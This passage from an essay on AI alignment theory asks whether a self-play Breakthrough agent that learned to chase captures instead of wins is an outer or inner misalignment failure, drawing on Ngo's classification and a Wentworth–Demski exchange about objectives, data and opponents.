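Without a base objective, it's harder to say whether training rewarded the wrong thing or the system generalized wrongly from correct rewards. The distinction is useful because designers would address the first problem by correcting the rewards and the second by varying the training situations.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) includes a proposal to classify failures by their causes. Outer alignment failures are those caused mainly by incorrect rewards in training, and inner alignment failures are those caused mainly by inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a network generalizes. The only rewards that matter are those the system received, so the classification doesn't require deciding what the reward function would have given in a new situation. It also doesn't require a function that ranks policies,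 which makes it attractive for self-play.

The Breakthrough agent was rewarded only for real wins, so the rewards were correct and the failure seems to be inner. But its opponents also contributed to the failure. If they had sacrificed pawns more often, captures would have led to fewer wins, and the agent might have learned to seek wins instead. Opponents are neither rewards nor inductive biases, so the proposal has no obvious place for them.

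In a comment on Demski's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that we can't separate an objective from the data. Swapping "true" and "false" in a classifier's training labels has the same effect as swapping them in its objective, so if a bad objective is an outer alignment problem, bad data must be one too. Wentworth would count a problem as inner alignment only when part of a system exploits flaws in the training algorithm's search. Demski replies that a single problem can be both inner and outer.

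Wentworth's argument also applies to opponents. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the moves rock, paper and scissors score 0, 1 and −1. Against one who always plays scissors, they score 1, −1 and 0. An agent that sees only its own moves and scores would learn the same thing whether an experimenter swapped the rock player for the scissors player or kept the rock player and changed the payoffs to 1, −1 and 0. By this reasoning, the Breakthrough agent's failure is an outer one, because it had the wrong opponents. But it is odd to call this a mistake in the designers' specification, since training produced the opponents and the designers may not have known what they would be like.

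Designers can still ask which change would have prevented the failure. They could retrain the Breakthrough agent three times, once with more opponents that sacrifice pawns, once with a different reward, and once with a different network, and check which of the new agents still chase captures. If only the new opponents help, the designers know what to fix, whether they call the failure inner or outer. If two of the changes each work, the failure has no single cause.
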